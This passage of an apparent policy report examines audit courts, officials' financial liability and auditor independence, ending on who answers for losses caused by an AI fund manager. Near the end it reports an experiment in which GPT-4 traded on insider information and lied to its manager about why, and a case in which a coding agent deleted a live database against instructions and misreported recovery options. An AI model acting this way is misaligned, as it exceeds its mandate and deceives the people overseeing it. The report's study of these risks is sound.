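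Public managers also fear blame where auditors cannot punish them. Battini and Decarolis cite a survey of 950 managers in a large German public body, which found that they made about a quarter of their most important decisions defensively. Germany's audit body cannot fine anybody, so some of the Italian fear must come from other sources, such as criminal law, superiors or the press. Some Italian lawyers doubt that the fear of signing exists at all, and Piccolo's *L'approccio difensivo nell'amministrazione attiva* (2025) devotes a section to their arguments.

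### Measuring the delay

Many Italian officials were worried enough about claims at the Corte to buy insurance against them, which gives one indication of how large the risk is. Between 2008 and 2026, public bodies could not pay for their staff's cover, so officials had to buy it themselves. In the 2020 survey, about a third of the officials who had attended the national administration school had a policy, as did more than half of the others.

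But the policies were cheap. In 2018 the typical premium was about €300 a year, and even cover of up to €5 million cost less than €400. At €400 each, a thousand officials pay €400,000 a year in premiums, so an insurer that makes no loss can expect to pay at most one claim of that size a year for every thousand officials it covers. Battini and Decarolis also think low risk most likely explains the low prices, although policies differ in whether they cover legal costs, which may worry officials more than the final order does.

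The two researchers also measured delay directly, using the time between the end of a project's design and the start of the tender, when an official can easily put off a decision or collect unnecessary opinions. On average, this stage lasted three times as long as planned. They then compared these delays with the number of rulings by the Corte's regional judges.

A simple comparison would be misleading, because a region with many projects could have both more rulings and more delays without one causing the other. The study instead used staffing changes in the Corte's regional offices between 2012 and 2017, chosen because they altered the number of rulings without otherwise affecting the projects. It found that more rulings led to longer delays, but the effect was small.

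The estimate covers only public works, and missing or impossible dates reduced its sample from about 79,500 projects to 16,537. It measures the effect of having somewhat more rulings in a region, so it can't show how officials would behave if nobody were liable.

### Choosing the procedure that auditors like

Officials can also protect themselves by changing how they buy. Battini and Decarolis found that Italian contract officials who made more use of one kind of auction were about 3% less likely to be reported to the police for abuse of office. This auction automatically excludes unusually low bids and awards the contract to the lowest remaining bid, which in practice makes the result close to a lottery. It leaves the official almost no choice, and earlier research had found it inefficient and open to collusion.

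Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz found a similar response in Chile, where the Contraloría used a scoring rule to decide which public bodies to audit more often. They compared bodies just above and just below the threshold, which were otherwise much alike. After an audit, purchasers held fewer competitive auctions and awarded more contracts directly to a chosen supplier. The law has more rules for auctions, so auditors carried out more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable direct contract. Officials could therefore face fewer checks by avoiding auctions, even though the law prefers them.

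Brazilians call their version of the fear of signing *apagão das canetas* (the blackout of the pens). The debate seems to rest mostly on officials' testimony and lawyers' arguments, but a 2016 working paper by Lichand, Lopes and Medeiros on the CGU's audits found results consistent with this fear. The audit programme reduced corruption in health spending, but municipalities also bought much less, and hospital beds and vaccination coverage got worse. Officials may have bought less because they could no longer profit from it or because they feared punishment for mistakes, and the data do not show which.

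### What Italy's suspension of liability changed

Italy suspended officials' liability for careless acts from July 2020 to December 2025, which should have been an ideal test of the fear of signing. If liability had been holding officials back, they should have signed more and faster during the suspension.

Contracts did speed up. Italy's anti-corruption authority, ANAC, found that the time between the bid deadline and contract signing was shorter in 2021–2022 than in 2018–2020 in Italy, France, Germany and Spain. It fell by far the most in Italy.

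The suspension may not have been the reason. IRPET (2020), a research institute of the Tuscan region, pointed out that the same decree of July 2020 rewrote many procurement rules to shorten the stages before building work could start. The decree also set deadlines for awarding contracts and made the official in charge personally liable for missing them, which ANAC suggests may explain the faster awards. If so, Italian officials hurried because the government had given them a new liability, the opposite of what supporters of the suspension claim.

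Public investment also rose after 2020, but Italy was then starting to spend its EU recovery money, which came with its own strict deadlines. The suspension applied to every official in the country from the same day, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. The end of the suspension could have given researchers another chance to measure its effect, but Parliament replaced the old rules within weeks.

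No one appears to have measured whether careless losses increased, either. The Corte's own cases would be the natural source, but the suspension prevented prosecutors from bringing them. In *La dubbia efficacia dello scudo erariale come strumento di tutela*, Cimini and Valentini (2022) doubted on legal grounds that the suspension would improve administration. They preferred a statutory definition of gross negligence, combined with stronger controls. Parliament adopted such a definition in 2026, too recently for anyone to have measured its effect.

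### Certainty, size and breadth

The best evidence concerns the chance of an audit. Three estimates, all of which Avis and colleagues report, point in the same direction:

| Place | Change in the chance of an audit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, experiment | Up by about 20 percentage points for a year | Share of purchases with waste or corruption fell by about 20% |
| Indonesia, experiment | From 4% to certain | Missing funds fell by 8 percentage points, from 24% |
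| Brazil, simulation | Up by 10 percentage points, roughly double | Corruption fell by 14.6% for first-term mayors and 9.3% for second-term mayors |

Zamboni and Litschig ran the Brazilian experiment with the CGU, which told 120 municipalities that, a year later, it would audit 30 of them. In Olken's experiment with village road projects in Indonesia, about 16% of the money went missing even when an audit was certain. Olken thought this was partly because the auditors mostly found mismanagement, which is hard to punish as theft.

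Much less is known about the size of the penalty. The best-known figure comes from the model that Avis and colleagues built. Suppose a mayor who cannot run again takes an amount *e*. The chance of legal action is *p* × *e*, where *p* rises with the risk of an audit, and the penalty is *b₀* + *b₁e*, so it grows with the amount he takes. He gains *e* and can expect to lose *p* × *e* × (*b₀* + *b₁e*). He does best if he stops at the point where taking a little more would cost him as much as it brings in:

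*e* = (1 − *p* × *b₀*) / (2 × *p* × *b₁*)

Raising either *p* or *b₁* lowers *e*. In the simulation, increasing the share of the stolen money that a mayor must pay by 10 percentage points reduced corruption by just under 10%. But the researchers had no data on penalties of different sizes. They assumed the values of *b₀* and *b₁*, and the formula guarantees that a higher *b₁* reduces corruption. None of these studies compares officials who faced large fines with those who faced small ones, so they provide no measured basis for choosing between France's six months' pay and Brazil's fine of up to 100% of the loss. Brazilian mayors probably feared arrest and a ban of at least five years from elected office most, and the size of a fine may have mattered little by comparison.

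The breadth of liability, meaning whether it covers carelessness as well as dishonesty, is the most disputed of the three. The Brazilian audits reduced corruption but not mismanagement. However, Avis and colleagues also found that mismanagement did not make legal action more likely, so careless mayors had little to fear. The result therefore cannot show whether fines for carelessness would make mayors more careful.

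That gap matters because carelessness may cost more than theft. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, whom Avis and colleagues cite, estimated that more than 80% of the waste in Italian public purchasing brought no benefit to the officials responsible. Limiting liability to dishonest conduct leaves most of that waste unpunished. But much of it may come from poor training or complicated rules, and the threat of a fine won't teach an official how to get a better price. In the 2020 survey, contract officials most often ranked better legal training and financial rewards for quick decisions as the top remedies.

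Vague rules may also frighten people more than severe ones. Among nearly 46,000 Italian contract officials, about 6% had faced a report for abuse of office, the least clearly defined offence on the list, compared with 1% for bribery, extortion and embezzlement together. Even an honest official who refused every bribe could not be sure of complying with the law on abuse of office. Parliament abolished that offence in 2024, and comparing procurement delays before and after the change could test whether officials now sign more readily.

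## Who controls an auditor that can punish

An unfair ruling by an audit court may cost an official years of pay, whereas an official whom the National Audit Office criticises unfairly keeps his salary and can reply in public. Auditors who can punish therefore have to give the people they accuse the protections of a defendant, and the government has more reason to care who the auditors are.

### The rules INTOSAI adopted in 2019

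INTOSAI's *Principles of jurisdictional activities of SAIs* (2019) contains twelve principles for audit bodies that judge officials. INTOSAI cannot enforce them, and each country applies them in its own way. But INTOSAI warns that breaching any one of several principles, such as those on independence and fair trial, can void a judgment.

A law must set out in advance whom the audit body can judge, what duties those people owe and what penalties they face. Italy's new statutory definition of gross negligence fits this principle better than the French ordinance, which lists ten offences but leaves the judges to decide what a serious fault is. INTOSAI does not specify how precise the law has to be.

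Auditors must also bring a case within a reasonable time. Evidence disappears, and without a deadline an official could face a claim long into retirement. INTOSAI lets each country count the time limit either from when the official broke the rule or from when somebody discovered it. Suppose an official signs a corrupt contract in 2018, auditors discover it in 2024 and the limit is five years. The claim expired in 2023 if the limit runs from the signature, but the prosecutor has until 2029 if it runs from the discovery.

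Another principle requires the judges to finish within a reasonable time, given the case's complexity. The purchase of the Pasadena refinery was complex, but a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court cancelled a fine over it almost nineteen years later.

The accused person has a right to a lawyer, a public hearing, prompt and detailed notice of the accusation, time to prepare and access to the whole file. The judges must base any sanction on evidence and give their reasons in the judgment. Without those reasons, the Genoa doctor whom the judges ordered to pay €945,000 could not have known why his share was 70% of the loss, or argued that it was too high.

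INTOSAI requires every judgment to be open to challenge, but a review by the members who gave the ruling may be enough. In Brazil, an official appeals to the Tribunal itself. The ordinary courts can annul its rulings for illegality or a procedural fault, but they generally do not reassess the accounts. A convicted French manager can appeal to a different court for a new hearing, which protects much better against factual mistakes.

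### Auditing, accusing and judging

An audit court usually learns of an offence from its own auditors. If those auditors also decided the case, they could acquit the accused official only by admitting that their audit was wrong. INTOSAI therefore requires that judges take no part in investigating a case they rule on, and that the prosecutor take no part in the decision.

Even when an audit court separates its judges from its auditors, a ruling may be annulled if the court has already published its view of the case. In 2000 the Conseil d'État annulled a ruling against a company, Labor Métal, because the Cour des comptes had described the affair in its annual public report before judging it. An office that only reports doesn't face this risk, so it can publish as soon as it is ready.

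The European Court of Human Rights gave the leading judgment on audit courts in *Martinie v. France*, in April 2006. A regional audit chamber had ordered a school accountant to repay nearly 200,000 francs, and he appealed to the Cour, which examined his appeal in private. The prosecutor attended, knew the reporting judge's opinion beforehand and could speak, while the accountant could do none of these things. The European judges held that France had violated his right to a fair trial because the hearing was closed and because the prosecutor had this advantage. They applied the fair-trial rules even though he faced a debt rather than a criminal charge, so a state cannot avoid those rules by treating repayment as bookkeeping.

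A French law of October 2008 separated the prosecutor, the investigating magistrate and the judges, and opened the hearings to the public. The system of fines in force since 2023 keeps that separation, although all three still belong to the same institution.

Brazil separates the roles least. The prosecutors attached to the Tribunal have a separate career, but the member in charge of a case directs the inquiry, can issue an urgent order alone, and then proposes the ruling and votes on it. John Magill combined even more roles in the Westminster case, but the councillors could have the whole case heard again in court.

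One remedy would be to leave punishment to ordinary judges outside the audit body. Rivosecchi instead defends Cavour's choice of a single court that both checks and judges. The practical argument for a single court is that auditors already know the accounts. Outside prosecutors have had mixed results. Brazil's police and prosecutors made good use of the federal government's audit reports, but French criminal authorities have obtained convictions in only 13% of the files that the audit courts have sent them since 2004.

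### Choosing and removing the auditors

Italy protected its audit judges from dismissal long before it stopped choosing them politically. Sucameli's *La riforma della Corte dei conti tra passato ed attualità* traces the protection to an 1859 decree. The cabinet chose the judges but could remove one only if a commission of the presidents and vice-presidents of both houses of parliament and of the Council of State agreed. Sucameli, a judge at the Corte who opposes the current reform, explains that judges with binding powers over the government needed protection from reprisals. Italy introduced entry by competitive examination only in the 1920s.

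| Country | Who chooses | How long they serve | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Competitive selection for most magistrates; the president of the Republic names the First President | Until retirement | Only a disciplinary procedure |
| Italy | Competitive examination for most magistrates; the government names some | Until retirement | Only a disciplinary procedure |
| Brazil | Congress names six of the nine members, the president three | Until the age of 75 | Only a court |
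| Britain | The Commons, on a motion that the prime minister and the chair of the Public Accounts Committee agree | Ten years, once | The monarch, if both houses of Parliament ask |
| Ghana | The president, after consulting the Council of State | Until retirement | The president, after the procedure for removing a senior judge |

Members of Brazil's Tribunal are often former politicians. Jhonatan de Jesus, who ordered the inspection of the central bank over Banco Master, was a federal deputy until the Chamber of Deputies elected him to the Tribunal in 2023. Supporters of this method can argue that elected representatives should choose the people who judge public spending. But a member may have to rule on former colleagues and party allies. Tenure until 75 means members don't need to please them after appointment, but it doesn't remove existing loyalties.

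Britain gives its national audit powers to one person, the Comptroller and Auditor General, who is an officer of the House of Commons. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee, who normally comes from the opposition, must agree to the appointment, so both sides have to accept the candidate. The Comptroller cannot serve a second term and so cannot win reappointment by pleasing ministers. This arrangement would protect a defendant poorly, because the same person would investigate and judge, but the Comptroller does not try or punish anyone.

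### Italy's decree on the Corte

*Legge 7 gennaio 2026, n. 1* caps what careless officials must repay, expands prior review and requires the government to reorganise the Corte by decree. Sportoletti (2026) counts the reorganisation among the reform's three main parts. The government is therefore redesigning the court that checks its decrees and judges its officials.

In evidence to the Chamber of Deputies in February 2025, the Corte dei conti (2025) asked for the widest possible contribution from legal experts, because the reform would affect functions of constitutional importance. On 22 January 2026, Giornale di Brescia's *Tavolo P.Chigi-Corte dei Conti per i decreti attuativi della riforma* (2026) reported that the prime minister's office and the Corte had set up a joint group, with equal membership, to draft the implementing decrees.

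The drafts that followed would change who runs the Corte's prosecutions. In June, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Corte conti, più poteri al Pg e sforbiciata ai presidenti* reported that, under the draft, the prosecutor general in Rome could take over investigations from the regional prosecutors. In September, the same paper's *Corte dei conti, più poteri a Roma e meno presidenti nelle Regioni* described a version in which the prosecutor general would work alongside them on claims above €10 million against local politicians, and on new questions or cases that cross regional borders. Having one person review the largest claims could make treatment more consistent across the country, but it would also give anyone who wanted to stop a claim a single person to pressure.

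According to AGI's *Corte dei conti, è scontro politico sul decreto e sulle nomine* (2026), Article 41 of the draft reserves forty posts of counsellor, a senior rank of magistrate, for people whom the government chooses without a competition. They must be at least 55 and belong to one of several groups, such as senior officials with twenty years' service, full professors of law or business, and experienced lawyers. Another group covers anyone whose character and whose work or studies make them fully suitable, which leaves the government a wide choice. The Corte's governing council must give an opinion on each candidate.

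The government already appoints some counsellors in this way, and forty people would be a minority among several hundred magistrates. But a trial panel usually has three judges, and the Corte's magistrates also object to a rule that would let presidents organise the panels without objective criteria fixed in advance. Courts normally assign judges by a rule that applies before anybody knows who the defendant is. If a president can choose the judges afterwards, a few appointees could matter a great deal in the cases that politicians care about.

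The magistrates' other main objection is that the law itself requires the Corte to exercise all its functions, including advising and judging, in a unified way. A magistrate who has approved a contract might then sit in the same section as the colleagues judging the person who signed it. The same law also asks for a clearer division between judges and prosecutors, which would bring Italy closer to INTOSAI's principle on impartiality.

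The opposition Democratic Party claims that the government has already acted on the reform. It told the news agency AGI that ministers had blocked ten appointments proposed by the Corte's governing council, calling them "inopportune" in view of rules not yet in force. According to the party, ministers never passed the proposals to the president of the Republic, who has the power to appoint.

On 4 August 2026 the cabinet gave the decree preliminary approval. Famiglia Cristiana reported that the audit magistrates were threatening to strike and that the association of ordinary judges had called the reform dangerous for citizens' rights. The government replied that a delegation from the Corte had helped to write most of the text, according to Il Fogliettone's *Il Consiglio dei ministri approva la riforma della Corte dei conti*. That is a fair answer to the charge that ministers acted alone, but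 the delegation was led by the prosecutor general, whose powers the decree increases, so his consent does not show that the regional prosecutors agreed.

The regions run by the centre-left then rejected the decree in the conference where the state negotiates with regional and local government, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Corte conti, salta l’intesa con le Regioni sulla riforma* reported on 13 November. Domani's *Mantovano perde il braccio di ferro sulla Corte dei conti* called this a largely unexpected victory for the Corte over Alfredo Mantovano, the undersecretary who had steered the reform. The cabinet can still override the regions, but it had not given the decree final approval by the end of November.

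Ordinary judges in Italy have stronger protection than audit judges. The constitution regulates their self-government, and voters rejected a constitutional reform of that system in a March 2026 referendum. For audit judges, the constitution provides that "the law" shall ensure their independence from the government, so a parliamentary majority can rewrite most of the details without asking the voters. Sucameli believes both reforms aimed to weaken judges against politicians. The government says it wants faster administration, but the legal weakness he identifies exists whatever its motives.

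### A minister in Paris and a forced leave in Accra

In February 2026 President Emmanuel Macron appointed Amélie de Montchalin as First President of the Cour des comptes. As his minister for public accounts, she had answered Senator Darnaud's complaints about the new system of fines. The Cour reports on the state budget every spring, so its first report under her concerned a budget she had helped to manage. She also presides over the appeal court for public managers. Parliament had no vote on the appointment. She was 40 and the post has no fixed term, so she could hold it for more than twenty-five years.

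French presidents have long appointed politicians as First President of the Cour, sometimes from the opposition, as when Nicolas Sarkozy chose the Socialist Didier Migaud in 2010. The First President cannot dismiss the Cour's magistrates or tell them how to vote, and de Montchalin can recuse herself from matters she handled as minister. Her appointment suggests that France takes more care in protecting its judges than in choosing their head. It is weaker evidence that anyone tried to influence a case.

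Ghana is a clearer example of pressure. In June 2020 President Nana Akufo-Addo told the Auditor-General, Daniel Domelevo, to take 123 days of accumulated leave, and extended it to 167 days when he objected. Domelevo had surcharged the president's senior minister some months earlier and was in a dispute with the chair of his board. His deputy ran the office while he was away. When Domelevo returned in March 2021, the board told him that, by its records, he had passed the retirement age of 60, and the president retired him.

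Ghana's constitution protects the Auditor-General from removal as strictly as it protects a senior judge. The president ordered Domelevo to take leave but never formally removed him, so that protection did not apply in time. In 2023, about two years after Domelevo had lost the post, the Supreme Court held that the order had been unconstitutional. No document proves that the surcharge was the reason for the order, but a rule against dismissal gives an auditor little protection if the government can force him out of the office in other ways.

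### Whether stronger powers bring stronger pressure

These cases suggest that governments try hardest to control the auditors who can hurt them most. This is plausible, because ministers can ignore a critical report but not a refusal to register a contract for a €13.5 billion bridge. If so, a state that gives its auditors more powers must also do more to defend them.

The best current figures cannot confirm it. In its 2023 survey, IDI scored the independence of audit bodies at 73 out of 100, one point lower than in 2020 among those that answered both times, and the third fall in a row. OECD/IDI report the figures in more detail:

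| Pressure on audit bodies, 2023 survey | Share |
|---|---|
| Heads who reported undue interference in their work | 10% |
| Severe interference in choosing what to audit | 15% |
| Interference in the budget process | 44% |
| Must submit their budget through the finance ministry | 74% |
| Can appeal against interference to a supreme court or its equivalent | 43% |

Fewer than half of audit institutions had full access to the information they needed, compared with 70% in 2017. But OECD/IDI do not separate these results into courts of accounts and report-only offices, so readers can't tell which kind lacks full access more often.

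IDI also runs an emergency procedure for audit bodies whose independence is under threat. It opened 18 cases between 2018 and 2025: nine in Europe, four in Latin America and the Caribbean, three in English-speaking Africa and two in French-speaking Africa. Most audit bodies in French-speaking Africa are courts of accounts and most in English-speaking Africa follow the British model, so the split in Africa doesn't support the claim. But the numbers are small, and they depend on who asks for help, which an auditor already controlled by the government is unlikely to do. There were no cases in Asia or the Arab countries, even though about a fifth of audit bodies there reported restrictions on information.

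Auditors that can only report can also face severe pressure, evidently because publicity alone can make them worth attacking. In September 2024 the Supreme Constitutional Court of Cyprus dismissed the auditor-general, Odysseas Michaelides, whose office could not fine anybody. The court dismissed him for misconduct at the request of the attorney-general, with whom he had quarrelled publicly. In the United States, a committee of the House of Representatives proposed in 2025 to cut the budget of the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit body, by almost half.

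Italy's reform of the Corte also did not begin as revenge for the court's refusal to register the bridge resolution. The Corte gave evidence on the planned reorganisation in February 2025, eight months before the refusal. The refusal may still have hardened the government's attitude.

Stronger audit powers seem to affect the form of government pressure on auditors more clearly than its frequency. Where auditors can only report, a government can cut their budget, withhold documents or ignore their findings. Where they can punish, it also benefits from deciding who becomes a judge, which judges hear a case and who may bring one, and it can ask parliament to narrow the offences or reduce the penalties. A fixed term and a protected budget may be enough to keep an office like the British one independent. A court of accounts also needs rules on appointments, panels and prosecutors that a government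 cannot easily change, and Italy's government has been rewriting those rules.

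## Who answers for a decision made by an AI manager

Judges need a defendant, and an AI fund manager cannot be one because software is not a legal person. No audit court appears to have ruled on a loss caused by an AI fund manager, and the laws on officials' financial liability in Italy, France and Brazil do not seem to mention such systems. Judges would have to apply rules written for human managers, along with a small body of law on algorithms that make decisions about citizens, and how they would do so can only be inferred.

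### What a sanction can still do

When Brazil's Tribunal punishes a manager, it can deter other managers with the threat of a fine, compensate the government through a repayment order, remove the person from control of public money with a ban, and condemn what they did in a published ruling. Each of these effects changes when the manager is an AI system.

The threat of punishment deters people who weigh what they might gain from misconduct against what they might lose. An AI system has no salary or career to lose. Its developers can train it to stay within its limits, but they have to do that before it trades. A court order issued two years after a loss changes nothing in the system unless somebody retrains or replaces it. The threat can therefore deter only the people who design, buy and supervise the system. It probably deters them less than it would deter a human fund manager, since they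 did not choose the trade and may think they could not have prevented it.

An AI manager owns nothing, so it cannot compensate the fund for a loss. A human manager could not repay a very large loss either, and Italy now caps what a careless official owes. The main difference for compensation is that an AI manager usually has a supplier, which may have far more money than any official.

An AI manager is easier to remove than a human one. A fund can withdraw its permission to trade within minutes, without a trial, because the system has no livelihood to protect. Deciding what a ban should cover is harder, because switching off one installation achieves little if the supplier releases a new version with the same flaw or another fund uses the same model under a different name.

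Removing an AI system can also cause problems. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) describes how the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets. Its staff then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. A fund that had dismissed its human traders would be worse off, because somebody would still have to manage the shares the system had bought.

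Public condemnation has much less force against an AI manager, because nobody can shame software. A published ruling would mainly warn other funds not to buy it. If the court blames "the algorithm", the public may stop asking who chose it, and those people could get off lightly.

### What judges have required of public algorithms

Italian judges have been rejecting the excuse that a program made the decision since 2019. In 2015 the education ministry hired teachers under a special national plan and let a program assign them to posts. Some experienced teachers ended up far from home, in subjects they had never taught. Within weeks, lower-ranked colleagues received the kind of posts those teachers had asked for, and nobody could explain why.

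The teachers won in April 2019, when the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, decided *Sentenza n. 2270* (2019). The court held that a program only applies a rule that people have made. Software has no discretion, so the authority must exercise its own when it designs the program. The program must contain a definite answer for every possible case, however unlikely. The authority must also keep testing and updating the program, especially if it learns from data.

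An AI fund manager could hardly meet the requirement to have a definite answer for every case, because its designers would not need a system that learns if they could write down the right investment for every state of the market.

In another dispute over teachers' posts, the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) was more permissive. It found no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions, but set two minimum conditions. People must be able to find out how the algorithm works and which criteria it applies, and the supplier cannot refuse to explain its product on grounds of commercial secrecy. The decision must also be attributable to the public body that holds the power, and that body must be able to check whether the result is logical and lawful.

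The ministry had argued that its algorithm only translated its instructions into mathematics. The judges replied that an authority must always prove this. They also quoted a 2017 text in which the European Parliament warned that traditional rules cannot identify who should pay when a robot makes its own decisions. They insisted that a public body be responsible for every decision, so that the traditional rules could still apply.

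Both cases were about whether the assignments were valid, not whether any official should pay for them. In the first, the ministry had to pay €6,000 in legal costs. A court can therefore attribute an algorithm's decision to a ministry without finding any person at fault, whereas a claim for financial liability is only about whether a person was at fault.

### The human who "remains" responsible

Article 14 of Italy's AI law, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (September 2025), allows public administrations to use AI only to support their decisions. The person who decides "remains solely responsible" for any measure or procedure in which the administration has used AI. Administrations must train their staff to use AI responsibly, but the law gives them no extra money for it.

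Article 14 is written for cases where a person makes each decision and AI helps. *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (Benelli, 2025) quotes a Consiglio di Stato ruling that draws the same distinction, between algorithms that make decisions and algorithms that only support a human decision. An AI fund manager that executes its own trades makes the decisions itself. If Article 14 applies to it, setting one up would break the law, and the official who approved it might have committed the "manifest breach" that counts as gross negligence.

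But the article may not apply, because it covers formal administrative measures and a public fund usually buys shares as a private investor would. A judge could decide that the rule protects citizens who receive official decisions and does not cover stock market orders. The word "solely" is also unclear. It may mean only that the machine does not share responsibility, but a supplier may argue that it shields the supplier too.

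The Conseil constitutionnel (2018) approved a French law that let administrations make individual decisions by algorithm alone, subject to conditions. The authority must understand and control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain in detail to the person concerned how it handled their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules cannot be the sole basis for such a decision unless the authority controls and validates the revisions. If the authority must keep the algorithm's workings secret, it cannot rely on the algorithm alone.

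This ruling concerns decisions about people, so it does not bind a fund that trades shares. By analogy, though, judges could ask whether the fund knew how its AI manager had changed since the fund approved it, and whether anyone had checked the change.

### The board that delegated

Suppose a public fund's board allows an AI manager to invest up to 5% of the fund in any one company. The system could keep to that limit and still lose money because the whole market falls. It could also break the limit by putting a fifth of the fund into one bank, then lose most of that money when the bank fails. Most audit courts would probably see no fault in the first loss if the board had set sensible limits. After the second, they would ask why nothing stopped the trade.

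The board itself decided to delegate and wrote the mandate. In the Italian derivatives case, the Court of Cassation separated the choice of a financial instrument from the way officials carried it out. On that reasoning, judges could not condemn a board merely for using an AI manager if the law allowed it, but they could examine whether the mandate limited concentration and borrowing and whether the board had kept the power to stop trading.

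A board could also say that its officials misinformed it. The Petrobras directors used this defence over the Pasadena refinery, and the Tribunal appears to have cleared them. If the board of an AI-run fund received a summary that left out failed tests, the blame would move to whoever wrote it.

Causation is hard to prove in the first kind of loss. A prosecutor would have to show that a careful board would have set a tighter limit and that the tighter limit would have prevented the loss. The second step is easy, because an analyst can recalculate the portfolio with a 2% limit instead of 5%. Hindsight is also most misleading at this step, since someone can always find a limit that would have prevented a past loss.

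### The official who approved the system

The official who approved the system is more exposed to liability than the board, because the approval leaves a file. If the file showed that the AI manager broke its limits during a trial, and the official certified that it had kept to them, that would be gross negligence under Italy's 2026 definition, which includes denying a fact that the file indisputably establishes. The judges would not need to know anything about the market or what happened later.

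If the official held no trial, the outcome would depend much more on the country. The Italian definition does not mention ordinary prudence, so a prosecutor might have to find a clear rule that required a trial. In Brazil, a fine would depend on whether even a person of less than normal diligence would have noticed the omission. In Ghana, simple negligence would be enough for a surcharge.

The prosecutor would then have to connect the missing trial to the loss. If the system's operator kept the approved version, experts could run the trial afterwards and see whether it would have revealed the fault. But many suppliers update their models, so the version that caused the loss may not be the one the official approved. The official could then reasonably say that the fault did not exist when he signed. If someone accepted the update without testing it, the blame would fall on them. Some services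 update without asking the customer, in which case the mistake was probably agreeing to a contract that allowed this.

### The staff who monitored it

Monitoring staff are easy to blame because they were watching when the money was lost. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the human nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

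An AI manager can place an order in a fraction of a second, so a supervisor cannot be at fault for failing to stop the first bad trade. She might be at fault for the tenth if she had received an alarm after the second. Judges would need to know what she saw, how long she had to react and whether she had the authority to switch the system off. A supervisor who could not switch it off could argue, as the head of administration in Marana-Golo did, that she had no authority to act.

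If a fund assigns one person to watch thousands of trades a day, that person cannot really oversee them, and the fault lies with the manager who designed the job. That senior official may therefore be a better defendant than the supervisor. South Africa's auditors already pursue the accounting officer even if somebody else caused the loss.

### The supplier

The supplier may know the most about the system and may be the only party able to repay a large loss, but it is the hardest to hold liable in an audit court, as the Morgan Stanley case showed.

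The Morgan Stanley ruling relied on the Treasury having assessed the derivatives itself, so it may not protect the supplier of an AI fund manager. If a firm runs the system and the system chooses the investments, the fund no longer assesses each trade itself. A prosecutor could then argue that the firm is doing the public body's work, which nobody could show Morgan Stanley had done. The argument is weaker if the firm only sold the software and the fund's staff configured and ran it. In Brazil, the Tribunal can already order a company that profited from a loss to repay it.

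Elsewhere, the fund would have to sue under its contract. Software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to roughly the fees paid. If a fund paid €1 million a year for a system and lost €100 million through it, it might recover about 1% of its loss. Judges might reasonably ask whether the official who agreed to that clause was careless.

The fund would also need evidence held by the supplier. In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit warned that governments can become dependent on outside suppliers, partly because of the suppliers' ownership rights. Italian administrative judges will not accept commercial secrecy as an excuse, but that does not help much if the supplier is abroad and never stored the records.

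Legal scholars are only starting to connect these questions with liability for public losses. Del Vecchio and Brignoli draw on the 2019 Italian rulings and the French decision, which they read as favourable to public use of AI. There do not yet appear to be any cases that could test such work.

### "I followed the system"

Each of these people could argue that the system had a good record and that it was reasonable to rely on it. Officials already use similar defences successfully. The regional prosecutor for Lazio closes a case if the administration followed an opinion from the Corte dei conti itself, according to the court's *Relazione del Procuratore regionale* (2025). Since 2026, an Italian official who relies on the opinion of a competent authority is not grossly negligent. When MPs questioned Martin Donnelly about Royal Mail, he answered that he had followed professional advice.

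An AI system is not a competent authority in this sense, but registration could give officials nearly the same protection. The contract with the AI manager might go to the Corte for prior review with the supplier's technical documents attached. If the Corte then missed its deadline, the 2026 law could protect the officials from a claim of gross negligence over errors in those documents too, even though no magistrate had read them.

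Accepting the system's record as a defence would also change how supervisors behave. A supervisor who overrides the system and loses money has to explain her own judgment, but if she lets it trade and it loses, she can point to its record. Over time nobody would override it, and the human check would serve only to protect the supervisors. This is a new form of the fear of signing, and it would be hard to detect because the fund would seem to be working smoothly.

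Italian judges have rejected a version of this argument. In a case about a teacher's transfer, the Tribunale di Bari's *Sentenza del 30.05.2023, n. 1565* (2023) held that entrusting a procedure to an AI system does not by itself make it lawful, and that the administration must show the system followed lawful criteria. But this ruling, too, concerns whether a decision is valid. A judge could annul the decision and still accept that the official's trust in the system was understandable and so not grossly negligent.

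A court of accounts should not always reject an official's defence that they relied on the AI system. If it did, officials would have good reason to avoid even a well-tested system that would invest better than people do. A fairer rule would make the official show that the fund had tested the system for this kind of investment, that market conditions were within the range tested and that nobody had ignored a warning. The official could prove all three from documents that existed before the loss.

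### When the risk is already known

The defence weakens as evidence accumulates that AI agents sometimes go beyond what their users allow. In one of the clearest experiments, in 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, had the language model GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio for an invented company. They pressed it to improve its results and gave it a tip about a merger that was not yet public. The model had been told that the company's management disapproved of insider trading. It often traded on the tip anyway, and usually gave its manager a false reason for the trade. Stricter instructions made this rarer but did not eliminate it.

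Something similar happened outside the laboratory in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database and then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

The experiment was artificial because it was designed to tempt the model. Neither case shows how often a particular fund manager would break its mandate. Later systems may follow instructions better, but they also work for longer without supervision. After these cases, a public fund can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen an AI agent exceeding its authority.

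A board can enforce its 5% limit by writing it into the AI system's instructions or by having the broker's computers reject any order that would exceed it. The broker's block works even if the system ignores its instructions. If a board relied on instructions alone and the system broke the limit, a prosecutor would have a strong case on causation, because the block would have stopped the trade.

Fault would still depend on the national test. A foreseeable risk could be enough under Ghana's negligence rule. In Italy, knowing about a general risk does not by itself breach a rule of law. The prosecutor would have a stronger case if the file contained the supplier's warning and the official had written that no such risk existed.

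There is evidence that AI systems can give their managers false explanations, so auditors could not treat a system's written reason for a trade as proof of why it traded. They would need the orders themselves, the data the system received and the record of which version was running.

### Audits of algorithms so far

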